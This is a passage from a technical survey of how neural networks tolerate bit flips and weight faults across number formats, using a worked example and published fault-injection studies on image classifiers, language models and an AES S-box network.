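Single-fault thresholds, in turn, do not show whether a prediction survives errors in many weights at once, which is the question Tsai and colleagues ask. In the example, any one hidden-layer weight can be wrong by 0.5 without changing the prediction, because the smallest threshold is 2/3. But if all six are wrong by 0.5 in the most harmful directions, A's logit falls from 5 to 3, B's rises from 3 to 5, and the network predicts B. The bound for every weight suits quantisation, which changes nearly all the weights slightly by rounding them. For one badly corrupted weight, it is better to compute an exact threshold or, if there are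 few enough possible faults, to test each one.

### Average damage from random failures

All the bounds so far describe the worst case. In *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, Wu, Wang and Grama (2024) define separate penalties for the average and worst cases. The first is the expected loss when faults follow a known probability distribution, and the second is the loss under the most damaging fault in a permitted set.

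Whether faults are random or adversarial affects how much training data a learner may need to find the most fault-tolerant model of a given type. Wu and colleagues prove that random faults do not raise the standard upper limit on the number of examples required. With adversarial faults, the number required can grow in proportion to the number of possible faulty versions of each model, even for a very simple type of model. These results concern choosing a model from data, not how large a fault a particular trained network can withstand.

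El-Mhamdi and colleagues study the average case for a given network. In their main model, each neuron in a layer crashes independently with a small probability q and outputs zero. To a first approximation, the mean change in an output is q times the sum of the effects of losing each neuron, and the variance is q times the sum of the squared effects. A standard inequality then gives an upper bound on the probability of a large error from the mean and variance.

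The running example is much too small to meet the method's assumptions, which include about 100 or more neurons per layer, but it shows how the method works. Losing neuron 1 reduces A's lead over B by 3, losing neuron 2 increases it by 0.5, and losing neuron 3 leaves it unchanged. If q is 1 in 1,000, the lead falls by 0.0025 on average, with a variance of about 0.009. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that A loses its lead of 2 is at most about 0.23%. The true probability is 0.1%, because the prediction changes exactly when neuron 1 crashes.

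So the network predicts A 99.9% of the time, yet it fails whenever neuron 1 crashes. An average like this can be reassuring across many devices, but it gives no information about a particular device in which a fault has already occurred.

In theory, networks also tolerate faults better when they spread a computation across many neurons. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare an output that averages n equal inputs with one that copies a single input. Both have the same average error, but the variance of the first is n times smaller because no single crash matters much. For larger networks, they approximate the effect of crashes with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function from its slopes. They warn that this fails for ReLU, so they assume a smooth network in which neighbouring neurons compute similar functions.

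A single-parameter threshold requires none of these assumptions and involves no probabilities. To find how often a fault exceeds its threshold, an engineer also needs to know how large real faults are, which depends on how the hardware stores each number.

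## How large real faults are in floating-point, fixed-point and binary weights

A 32-bit number has 32 possible single-bit flips and so 32 possible values of δ. An engineer can find the dangerous flips for a given input by listing all 32 values, discarding those in the harmless direction and comparing the rest with the threshold.

### 32-bit floating point

The standard 32-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e (a whole number from 0 to 255) and 23 for the mantissa m (a fraction from 0 to just under 1). Apart from some special codes, the number is

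(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

For 0.5, which is 2^−1, the stored exponent is 126 and the mantissa is zero.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works out the size of each flip for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same sign and exponent fields as float32 but a shorter mantissa. A sign flip changes the number by twice its size, and a mantissa flip changes it by at most half its size. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, up to 2^128 for the top bit, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor.

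The table applies this to two output weights from neuron 1 in the running example. For the input (1, 2), a single fault does not change the predicted class if it raises B's weight of 0.5 by less than 1 or lowers A's weight of 2 by less than 1.

| Flipped bit | B's weight of 0.5 becomes | Predicted class | A's weight of 2 becomes | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | A | −2 | B |
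| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | B | 0 | B |
| Any other exponent bit | at most 1 | A | at least 4 | A |
| Any mantissa bit | at most 0.75 | A | at most 3 | A |

Only one of the 32 flips is dangerous for B's weight, and two are dangerous for A's. The dangerous flip in B's weight exceeds the threshold by so much that B's logit overflows to infinity. Neuron 1's activation of 2 doubles the flipped weight to 2^128, just above the format's largest finite number. Argmax still returns B, but softmax divides infinity by infinity and produces "not a number".

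The top exponent bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2. If the magnitude is below 1, flipping that bit usually gives an enormous result, although zero becomes only 2. If the magnitude is at least 1 but below 2, the flip sets the exponent to 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number", so 1 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes "not a number". *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) reports that the 32-bit weights of its image classifiers typically lay between −1 and 1, so flipping the top exponent bit of almost any weight in such a network can cause an extreme fault.

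One flip can move a floating-point weight away from zero almost without limit, but it can move the weight towards and past zero by at most twice its size, so the risk depends on which direction would change the prediction. C's weight from neuron 2 is −1 and would have to increase by at least 4 to change the prediction. The largest increase from any flip is 2, when the sign changes, so all 32 flips are harmless. With positive activations, the output weights most at risk are positive weights into rivals and negative weights into the predicted class. In hidden layers, ReLU can turn a huge negative value into zero. This fits the finding in *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) that sudden jumps in positive parameters did more harm than jumps in negative ones.

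The same check on all 12 output parameters of the example finds nine dangerous bits out of 384. Six change the class or produce a tie, and three make a logit "not a number". Two of these three are in weights from neuron 3, which become infinite and are then multiplied by an activation of zero. Seven of the nine are top exponent bits and two are sign bits, so none are in the mantissa.

### 8-bit fixed point

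A fixed-point format represents each weight as a whole number of equal steps. In 8-bit two's complement, the lower seven bits add 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 steps when set, and the top bit adds −128. With a step of 1/32, weights can range from −4 to just under 4. The value 0.5 is 16 steps, or 00010000 in binary.

| Flipped bit counts | 0.5 becomes | δ | Result for B's weight from neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
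| 1 step | 0.53125 | +0.03125 | Harmless |
| 2 steps | 0.5625 | +0.0625 | Harmless |
| 4 steps | 0.625 | +0.125 | Harmless |
| 8 steps | 0.75 | +0.25 | Harmless |
| 16 steps | 0 | −0.5 | Harmless |
| 32 steps | 1.5 | +1 | A and B tie |
| 64 steps | 2.5 | +2 | B replaces A |
| −128 steps | −3.5 | −4 | Harmless |

One flip changes the class, one produces a tie and six are harmless. The largest error, −4, is harmless because it lowers a rival's logit. For A's weight of 2, two of the eight flips are dangerous. They change the weight to 0 and −2, the same wrong values as in floating point.

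Flipping one bit of a b-bit fixed-point number changes it by at most 2^(b−1) steps, which in this example is 128 steps, or 4. Yayla and Kumar print the limit as k × Δ < 2^(b−1), where k is the number of levels crossed and Δ is the step size. The correct limit is k × Δ ≤ 2^(b−1) × Δ, because the right-hand side needs the step size and a flip of the top bit reaches the limit exactly. With a step of 1/32, the printed limit of 128 holds but is 32 times too large. With a step of 1, the printed limit fails for the top bit, because flipping it changes the number by exactly 128.

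If every threshold in the network for a given input is above the corrected limit of 2^(n−1) steps, no single flip can change the prediction. The running example is far from this, since its smallest threshold is 2/3 and the largest change is 4. An engineer could get closer by training for larger gaps or by narrowing the range of the weights. Halving the range with the same number of bits halves the step size, and so halves every possible error.

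The size of a fault also depends on how the weight is encoded in binary. If a rival's weight is −0.5 in two's complement, flipping the top bit gives 3.5, an increase of 4. In a sign-magnitude code, which stores the sign separately from the size, the same flip would give 0.5, an increase of only 1. Ko and colleagues describe an earlier error-correction scheme that stores 8-bit weights this way, although it does so to free rarely used high-order bits for error checking.

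### Scales shared by many weights

Most networks with integer weights also store a scale, the number that converts integer steps into real values. It is often a floating-point number that a whole layer shares. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, point out that a bit flip in the scale distorts every weight in the layer, so the thresholds for individual weights do not apply.

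Suppose the nine output weights of the example share a scale of 1/32, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, and the biases are stored separately. If a fault multiplies the scale by c, the logits of A, B and C become 5c, 2.5c + 0.5 and c. A has the largest logit only if c is above 0.2. In exact arithmetic, a larger scale does not change the prediction, because it widens A's lead.

Six of the scale's 32 bits are dangerous if flipped. Flipping any one of four exponent bits shrinks the scale by a factor of 256 or more, which leaves B ahead because of its bias of 0.5. Flipping the sign bit reverses the signs of the weighted sums, so C wins. Flipping the top exponent bit makes all three logits overflow to infinity, assuming the program applies the scale after adding the products. No single weight in the output layer has as many dangerous bits.

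A random bit flip rarely hits the shared numbers in a large layer. Bacellar and colleagues compute this chance by dividing the number of bits in the shared numbers by the total in the layer. For a million 8-bit weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point (a shared offset), the chance is about five in a million.

Newer formats use many more scales. In MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, each weight has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists its possible sizes before scaling as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Flipping one of these bits changes the weight by at most 12 times the scale, when 6 becomes −6. But each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) describes as a power of two between 2^−127 and 2^127, with one code reserved to mark the whole block as "not a number".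 Flipping the top bit of a scale of 1 gives that reserved code and makes all 32 weights undefined. The format has one such bit per 32 weights, instead of one in every weight.

NVIDIA's NVFP4 format reduces the damage to a block. Each block of 16 weights shares a scale with a 4-bit exponent, so flipping one exponent bit changes an ordinary scale by a factor of at most 256. The format also has a 32-bit floating-point scale for the whole weight array, which a bit flip can still change by a factor of 2^128.

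### Binary weights

A binarised network restricts weights and hidden activations to +1 and −1 and stores each weight in one bit. Flipping any of these bits reverses the sign of one product, so the neuron's weighted sum rises or falls by 2.

A hidden neuron compares its sum h with a whole-number threshold s, which is a stored parameter and unrelated to the tolerance threshold. The neuron outputs +1 if h is greater than s and −1 otherwise. Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks*, measure the neuron's distance from switching as

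T = |h − s − 1/2|

The half ensures that T is never zero. They prove that the output stays the same after any T/2 weight flips, rounded down.

To see why, suppose the output is +1, so h − s − 1/2 = T. If q flips occur and q is at most T/2, the sum falls by at most 2q, which is at most T, so h − s − 1/2 remains zero or more. It cannot be exactly zero, because h and s are whole numbers, so h is still above s and the output is still +1. If the output is −1, the same argument works with rises in the sum instead of falls.

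A neuron with a sum of 7 and a threshold of 0 has T = 6.5, and half of that, rounded down, is 3. Three flips that each lower the sum bring it to 1, so the output is still +1. A fourth brings it to −1 and switches the output. Three is therefore the exact worst-case limit for this neuron, although its output could stay the same after more flips if some of them raised the sum.

The first layer needs a correction because its inputs are not restricted to +1 and −1. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, one flipped weight can change the sum by up to 510. Buschjäger and colleagues account for this by dividing the distance by the largest input value.

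The output layer has no activation function, so its limit depends on the margin. Suppose that q output weights flip. Each flip can lower the predicted class's logit by 2 or raise a rival's by 2, so no gap shrinks by more than 2q. The predicted class stays strictly ahead if

2q < margin

The largest safe number of flips, q, is half the margin, rounded up to a whole number, minus one. With a margin of 8, no three flips can change the prediction, but four can produce a tie. Four such flips always exist, because a gap of 8 requires at least four hidden neurons whose products are +1 for the predicted class and −1 for the rival. Reversing one of the two products at each of four such neurons closes the gap.

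Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Margin-Maximization in Binarized Neural Networks for Optimizing Bit Error Tolerance*, derive the same count and extend it to flipped inputs of the output layer. They count flips separately for each output neuron, but all classes share the same hidden activations, so one flipped activation can lower the predicted class's logit by 2 and raise a rival's by 2, narrowing the gap by 4. With a margin of 4, the formula allows one flip, but a single flipped activation can produce a tie. The formula remains correct if that activation counts as two flips, one for each logit.

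Under the single-fault model, a margin above 2 withstands any flip in an output weight. In a fully connected network, a margin above 4 also withstands any flip in the last hidden layer's weights, since such a fault can switch only one neuron. A fault in an earlier layer can switch several neurons in later layers, so neither margin is enough on its own.

### Does lower precision improve tolerance?

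Bacellar and colleagues argue that lower precision consistently improves resistance to bit flips, but Yayla and Kumar write that using fewer bits in uniform quantisation does not necessarily improve it. The disagreement is easier to resolve when range and step size are considered separately. A smaller range makes the most extreme faults smaller, but fewer levels across the same range make the steps between adjacent levels larger.

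The next table shows, for each of seven formats, how many bit flips would raise B's weight of 0.5 by at least 1, the increase that produces a tie.

| Format | Largest value after one flip | Dangerous flips |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 1 of 32 |
| bfloat16 (8 exponent bits) | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 1 of 16 |
| 16-bit floating point (5 exponent bits) | 32,768 | 1 of 16 |
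| 8-bit floating point (4 exponent bits) | 128 | 1 of 8 |
| 4-bit floating point, scale 1 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 8-bit fixed point, step 1/32 | 2.5 | 2 of 8 |
| 4-bit fixed point, step 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 of 4 |

For this input, the narrow formats are no safer. If exactly one random bit of the weight flips, the chance of a changed class or a tie is about 3% in 32-bit floating point and 50% in either 4-bit format. If every bit has the same small chance of flipping, a dangerous flip is still about twice as likely in the fixed-point weight as in the 32-bit floating-point weight.

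When a fault persists over many inputs, fixed point protects accuracy much better than the count of dangerous flips for one low-margin input suggests. If a floating-point flip changes the weight to 1.7 × 10^38, the network predicts B for practically every input that activates neuron 1. If a fixed-point flip changes it to 2.5, the prediction can change only for inputs where the winning class leads B by at most twice neuron 1's activation.

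This protection comes from the limited range rather than from having few bits. The two fixed-point rows have the same range and the same dangerous flips, +1 and +2. Going from 8 bits to 4 removes only the flips of 1/32, 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, which are all harmless here.

The theory of Bacellar and colleagues gives the same result after adjusting for range. For a small bit error rate p, the expected squared error per n-bit integer weight is close to p × (4^n − 1)/3, multiplied by the square of the input. This formula sets the step size to 1, so an 8-bit weight has 16 times the range of a 4-bit weight. When both have the same range, as in the table, the squares of the possible changes add up to about 21.33 for 8 bits and 21.25 for 4 bits, so the expected squared error is only about 0.4% lower at 4 bits.

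Their experiments are stronger evidence against floating point. They trained networks with weights in formats from 32-bit floating point down to binary, flipped each bit with the same probability, and averaged about 100 trials per setting. The floating-point models collapsed at a bit error rate of around 1 in 100,000, while the binary models remained usable up to about 1 in 1,000. The integer models used a shared scale because networks with pure integer weights were not accurate enough even without faults.

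Short formats have an advantage at an equal bit error rate because they have fewer bits to flip, but this explains only part of the difference. With 28-by-28-pixel images as inputs and ten classes, the basic network of 256 hidden neurons has about 204,000 parameters. At the rate where floating point collapsed, a 32-bit version has about 65 flips on average, about two of them in top exponent bits. At the highest rate the binary models withstood, a binary version of the same size has about 200. The binary network therefore withstood more flips, so much of its advantage must come from the smaller error each flip causes.

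Other results also suggest that a format's exponent affects how vulnerable it is to bit flips. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected bit flips into the computations of language models and found that the models recovered best with quantised integers, followed by 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Length alone does not explain this ranking, since the two 16-bit formats fell on either side of the 32-bit one. An exponent flip can multiply a value by at most 65,536 in 16-bit floating point, against 2^128 in bfloat16. Bfloat16 probably did worse than the 32-bit format because half its bits are exponent bits, compared with a quarter in the 32-bit format. For stored weights, Hong and colleagues had already found that low precision cut the share of vulnerable parameters from about 50% to 1–2% in networks for handwritten digits.

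Moderate errors can also do serious damage when there are many of them. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) forced the lowest exponent bit of 16-bit floating-point numbers to 1, which at most doubles an ordinary value. Perplexity rose by 5% when 0.1% of the stored numbers were affected, but it rose 30-fold when 5% were.

Breier and colleagues used physical faults to compare number formats. They loaded the weights of four image classifiers into a memory chip, 4 megabytes at a time, and fired one electromagnetic pulse at the chip. The pulse flipped about 6% to 7.5% of the bits in every format. The 32-bit models fell to nearly random accuracy no matter which section was damaged. A VGG-11 network with 8-bit integer weights kept 68% accuracy, almost its original level, after damage to a middle section, even though a 4-megabyte section holds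 four times as many 8-bit weights as 32-bit weights.

Reducing the integers further, to 4 bits, made the networks less tolerant of faults. After damage to the last section, VGG-11 kept 54% accuracy with 8-bit weights but only 20% with 4-bit weights. ResNet-50, another image classifier, kept 49% and 22%, respectively. Part of this difference comes from the test, because each section holds twice as many 4-bit weights and each corrupted byte damages two of them.

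The integers' advantage over floating point may also depend on the pattern of errors the pulse caused. Many damaged bytes contained all ones, or all ones except for a final zero. In two's-complement code, these bytes stand for −1 and −2 steps, which are close to zero for an 8-bit weight. Breier and colleagues describe this code but say that such a byte sets an integer weight to its maximum value. The pulse therefore set many integer weights close to zero, while similar bytes in the exponent of a 32-bit weight produced enormous or undefined values. A pulse that often left 01111111, the code for +127 steps, would be a harder test of 8-bit integers.

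## What fault-injection experiments found, and how the conditions compare

Engineers usually measure how faults affect a classifier across many inputs by fault injection, which means corrupting the network on purpose and counting how many predictions change. For faults in the output layer, they can get the same count without corrupting the network by comparing the fault with each input's tolerance threshold.

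### From thresholds to a failure curve

When a fault raises the output bias of class k by δ, inputs already assigned to k keep their class. Any other input changes class if its highest logit exceeds its logit for k by δ or less, counting a tie as a change. The failure rate is the fraction of inputs that change class, and a failure curve plots this rate against δ.

An engineer can plot the number of changed predictions against fault size after running each input once without a fault. For each input, the engineer subtracts the logit of class k from the top logit, then sorts these gaps. Each gap is a fault size at which another prediction changes. The table shows the sorted gaps for class B and five inputs to the running example.

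| Input | Predicted class | Gap to B | Activation of neuron 1 | Gap ÷ activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| (1, 2) | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 4) | A | 2.5 | 3 | 0.83 |
| (2, 2) | A | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| (0, 1) | B | – | 0.5 | – |

If B's bias rises by 1, only the prediction for (4, 0) changes, so the failure rate is 20%. It reaches 40% at a rise of 2, 60% at 2.5 and 80% at 4. Larger rises leave it at 80%, because the network already predicts B for (0, 1).

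For an output weight, the engineer divides each gap by the activation that the weight multiplies, as in the last column. Raising B's weight from neuron 1 by 1 changes three predictions, while raising B's bias by 1 changes one. The order of failure also differs. As shown earlier, (1, 4) fails before (1, 2) even though its gap is larger.

Lowering a class's bias can change the prediction only for inputs that the network assigns to that class, and each prediction changes when the reduction reaches that input's margin. For (2, 2), the prediction changes when A's bias falls by 3 rather than 4, because the runner-up is C.

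To predict the failure rate for a random bit flip, the engineer reads the curves at the error sizes that the number format allows. In the 8-bit fixed-point format used earlier, one flip can change B's weight of 0.5 by +1/32, +1/16, +1/8, +1/4, +1, +2, −0.5 or −4. From smallest to largest, the six increases change 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4 of the five predictions. Each of the two decreases changes one prediction, because B leads A by only 0.25 for (0, 1). In total, 11 of the 40 combinations of flip and input change the prediction, a failure rate of 27.5%.

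The saving grows with the size of the network. With 256 hidden neurons, ten classes and 10,000 test images, 10,000 fault-free runs give the curves for all 2,570 output parameters. Injecting every possible flip into 32-bit versions of those parameters would take about 822 million runs. If the network has only one hidden layer, the same runs also give the curves for the hidden parameters, as long as the pre-activations are stored. Deeper networks need the step-by-step search for each input. Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues consider fault injection prohibitively slow for deep networks at an acceptable level of confidence, so they propose a semi-analytical method in *DeepVigor+* (2024).

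For small faults, a bias's failure curve is nearly straight, and its slope is the density of inputs with gaps near zero. If 2% of inputs have a gap to k below 0.1, spread evenly over that range, raising k's bias by 0.05 changes about 1% of predictions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) proves a similar rule for small random errors in every logit, where the share of changed predictions is about half the product of the density of near-zero margins and the average size of the change in the margin. The factor of one half appears because an error is as likely to widen a margin as to narrow it.

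### Do predictions with small gaps change first?

Several studies of language models record both logit margins and changes in predictions. These studies disturb the whole computation rather than one parameter, so they test only whether predictions with small margins are the most likely to change.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the cleanest result. Processing a text in a batch with others slightly alters the rounding in a model's arithmetic. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32, its top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps with the smallest gaps between the top two tokens' scores. Repeating the unbatched runs changed no tokens. About 96% of the steps in the small-gap group kept their token under batching, so a change was unlikely even when the gap was small.

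Changing the number format has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that the margin differed by a factor of about 150 between cases where the output diverged and cases where it did not. The size of the error inside the model did not distinguish the two groups.

A rule based on typical noise can fail, however. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers so that software can pick the better of two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 88.9% of the reversed choices had an original margin of less than twice the typical error. When language models acted as judges, the same rule failed in two of six settings. In the worse one, it predicted that 23.6% of choices would reverse, and 37.6% did. Some of the reversed choices had margins three to five times the typical error, where normally distributed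 noise would reverse almost none. Floating-point bit flips are a more extreme case, since most cause tiny errors and a few cause enormous ones.

Wrong predictions also tend to change more easily than correct ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measures the margin as the difference in probability between a model's top two answers. In tests of quantised models, answers with small margins changed more often, and correct answers had larger margins on average than wrong ones. An experiment that counts only correct answers that become wrong therefore leaves out many of the predictions most likely to change.

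*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval* (2026) proves that, for every limit on the error in the logits, the gap identifies exactly which inputs' predictions could change, and that any other score that does so must rank inputs in the same order as the gap. This is consistent with (1, 4) failing before (1, 2) in the table above, because the proof assumes the same limit on logit error for every input, while one corrupted weight produces a larger error on inputs that activate its neuron more strongly.

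### The AES S-box experiment

Alam and colleagues exhaustively tested single-parameter faults in networks that imitate one step of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. The step combines one byte of the message with one byte of the secret key and looks up the result in the S-box, a fixed table of 256 entries. Each network learns this step for a single key byte. It has eight inputs (one for each bit of the message byte), 128 hidden neurons, and 256 outputs (one for each value in the table).

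After the network was trained to 100% accuracy, its parameters were converted to integers. Keeping more digits after the decimal point made the first-layer weights more tolerant of faults but the second-layer weights and hidden biases less tolerant. Keeping one digit gave the fewest faults overall, so that setting was chosen. Adding hidden neurons reduced the fault rate in every group of parameters.

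They then combined every parameter with every wrong value it could hold and every input, for a total of 264,011,776 cases. That is about 30 wrong values per parameter, roughly what a 5-bit integer allows.

| Parameters | Number | Failures | Failures per 1,000 parameters | Failures after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 1,024 | 147 | 144 | 0 |
| Hidden biases | 128 | 21 | 164 | 0 |
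| Second-layer weights | 32,768 | 6,810 | 208 | 32 |
| Output biases | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34,176 | 6,978 | 204 | 32 |

The standard network failed in about 1 case in 38,000. After retraining with L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared parameters, it failed in 1 case in 8.25 million, or 218 times less often.

The pattern in the experiments broadly fits the conditions. If activations are often above 1, an error in an output weight can change the predicted class even when an error of the same size in any output bias would not.

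An error in a first-layer weight acts like a hidden-bias error for the half of the inputs whose bit is 1 and has no effect for the rest. If errors in weights and biases were the same sizes, first-layer weights should therefore fail about half as often as hidden biases. They failed about nine tenths as often, with 144 failures per 1,000 weights and 164 per 1,000 biases. Differences in the range of wrong values could explain this, and so could chance, since only 21 failures came from biases.

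A direct test would compare predicted and measured thresholds, but Alam and colleagues do not report predictions alongside their counts. The test would take little computation. For each of the 256 inputs, the logits and activations give a threshold for every second-layer weight. The number of wrong values at or beyond those thresholds should match the 6,810 failures, apart from ties. The published error in the input-weight formula would not affect this part of the test.

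### What the retraining and the hardware checks add

The drop from 6,978 failures to 32 does not show that the conditions caused the improvement. Alam and colleagues present L2 regularisation as a way to impose the conditions, but the L2 penalty includes neither a logit gap nor a threshold. They also looked for models that met the conditions and reported one that did much better than the standard network, so the result may not be typical of retraining.

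Smaller parameters alone would make the output weights less tolerant. Suppose every hidden-layer parameter and output weight shrinks to half its size and every output bias to a quarter. The activations are then half as large and the logit gaps a quarter as large. An output weight's threshold is a gap divided by an activation, so it falls by half. A narrower range of wrong values does not seem to explain the gain either, because the total number of cases is the same before and after retraining.

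L2 regularisation may have helped by spreading the computation across neurons. If the neurons are equally active, one weight of 4 contributes as much to a logit as four weights of 1, but the single weight incurs a penalty of 16, while the four together incur a penalty of 4. Training therefore favours several small contributions over one large one, which may make the network depend less on any single neuron. Testing this explanation would require the logit gaps and activations of both networks.

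Networks with more hidden neurons also failed less often. An ordinary network with eight failed in 0.16% of cases, while retrained networks with 32, 64 and 128 failed in 0.04%, 0.0027% and 0.000012%, respectively. The retrained network with 64 matched an ordinary one with 128. The largest network was much slower than the usual lookup table, taking 753 microseconds per byte on the test chip compared with about 4 nanoseconds.

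Alam and colleagues also tested the retrained network on that chip by causing glitches, or brief disturbances, in the chip's clock at different moments. They report that the results agreed with the simulation, but they don't say how many glitches they caused or how many failures occurred. With an expected failure rate of 1 in 8.25 million, a test of ordinary length would probably produce no failures. If 10,000 glitches caused no failures, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 3,300. A clock glitch can also corrupt a calculation in progress, which the fault model does not cover.

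The same paper reports 87% tolerance for a network under laser attack. That network had two hidden layers, of 400 and 200 neurons, and ran on a microcontroller. The laser disturbed the order in which the processor executed instructions. Its 13% failure rate is about 5,000 times the simulated rate for the standard S-box network, but the two rates measure different things, because one skipped instruction can corrupt many values at once.

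### One flipped bit in nineteen image classifiers

Hong and colleagues ran the best-known early survey of single bit flips in larger networks, all with 32-bit floating-point parameters. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. They tested every bit in the smallest models and used less exhaustive tests for the others.

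| Images | Models | Bits tested | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8 | All | 45–51% in seven models, 99% in one |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6 | Exponent bits | 41–47% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 5 | Top exponent bit of 20,000 sampled parameters | 41–49% |

Each of the 19 models had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit cut accuracy by more than 90%. The share of vulnerable parameters hardly depended on model size and stayed near 50% when the layers were made twice as wide. The lowest share for ImageNet was 40.8%, for InceptionV3, because that model contains extra classifiers that it uses only during training. Without them, the share rises to 46.5%.

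ReLU cuts off negative values but not large positive ones, which explains why the share of vulnerable weights is so often about half. In a typical hidden layer, the incoming activations are zero or positive. If a bit flip makes a positive weight enormous, the neuron can produce a huge activation, which ReLU passes on. If the enormous weight is negative, ReLU turns the neuron off, and the network loses no more than that neuron's normal contribution. Since about half of a network's weights are positive, about half should be vulnerable.

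The 99% model supports this account. It differs from one of the 50% models only in using PReLU, a leaky ReLU whose slope is learned in training, so a very negative pre-activation gives a very negative activation. This change alone raised the vulnerable share from 50.2% to 99.2%.

Hong and colleagues also found vulnerable negative parameters in the first and last layers of a ReLU network. The output-layer conditions explain those in the last layer, where no ReLU follows. They also predict that, with ten equally common classes, an enormous positive weight into a class can eliminate about 90% of the correct answers, because the network chooses that class whenever the neuron is active. An enormous negative weight only stops the network from choosing that class, which eliminates about 10%. This is right at the cut-off for counting a parameter as vulnerable, so small differences could decide whether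 a negative output weight qualifies.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted parameter in the first layer acts like a corrupted input. The sign of the pixels may also matter. When pixel values are centred on zero, dark pixels are negative, so multiplying one by a very large negative weight gives a very large positive result.

The damage depends on the number format as well as on ReLU. In LeNet-5, one of the digit classifiers, 49% of the parameters were vulnerable in the 32-bit floating-point version, and none were in the 8-bit version. Floating point makes parameters vulnerable by allowing enormous errors, and ReLU protects about half of the parameters from those errors.

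The cut-off also leaves out faults that affect only a few inputs. In a separate test, Hong and colleagues counted flips that changed the predicted class of one chosen image to a chosen target while lowering accuracy by less than 5%. In the smallest digit classifier, 141 flips each caused a particular 4 to be classified as a 6, and 209 each caused a particular 6 to be classified as a 0. Each of these faults exceeds the tolerance threshold for that image, although it would barely change the accuracy score.

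### Capping the activations

If a large activation does the damage, limiting activations should prevent much of it. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which is ReLU with its output capped at 6. They also tried capping each layer at the largest activation it produced on fault-free images.

| Network | Activation function | Accuracy without faults | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
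| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Limit set for each layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | Limit set for each layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

In AlexNet, ReLU6 cut the vulnerable share from 47% to 3%, but it also reduced accuracy by almost a third, because activations above 6 are normal in that network. Setting a separate limit for each layer gave nearly the same protection without reducing accuracy. A small digit classifier trained with ReLU6 from the start kept its accuracy, and its vulnerable share fell from 50.2% to 1.4%.

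An engineer can use the conditions to check whether capping a neuron's activation gives full protection. The cap limits how far the activation can rise, just as zero limits how far it can fall, so the engineer can set the activation to the cap and recompute the logits. If the predicted class still leads, no rise in that neuron's bias can change the prediction, at least when the fault is in the last hidden layer.

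Suppose the running example caps activations at 2, the largest value that occurs for the input (1, 2). Raising neuron 2 to the cap gives logits of 6 for A and 4.5 for B, so its bias can now rise by any amount without changing the prediction. Raising neuron 3 to the cap gives 3 for A and 5 for B, so a fault in neuron 3 can still change the prediction. Capping the hidden activations also doesn't protect against faults in the output layer. Hong and colleagues found that ReLU6 failed to protect the last layer of the digit classifier. This limitation may also partly explain why some parameters in AlexNet and VGG16 remained vulnerable.

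In later theoretical work, Bacellar and colleagues also find that bounded activations reduce the expected error from random bit flips, as do sparse connections and fewer layers.

### Recent measurements of single faults

The recent study most closely related to the tolerance thresholds is by Bires and colleagues, who flip one bit at a time and count a failure whenever the top class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. They show that flipping the same bit can be harmless for some stored values and very damaging for others, so they sample different ranges of values separately. For all the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier, this took 79,426 injections and an hour and a half. An established sampling method needed 753,050 injections and more than 14 hours, and the two methods gave almost identical estimates of the failure rates.

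Grouping faults by stored value accounts for the size of δ but not for the threshold, which also depends on the input's logit gaps. Bires and colleagues do not record these gaps, although each fault-free run produces the logits needed to compute them.

Sampling can also miss small differences in failure rates. Bires and colleagues aim for an error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence. The standard S-box network failed in 0.0026% of cases, so a campaign with that error target could not reliably distinguish it from a network that never fails, or from the retrained one.

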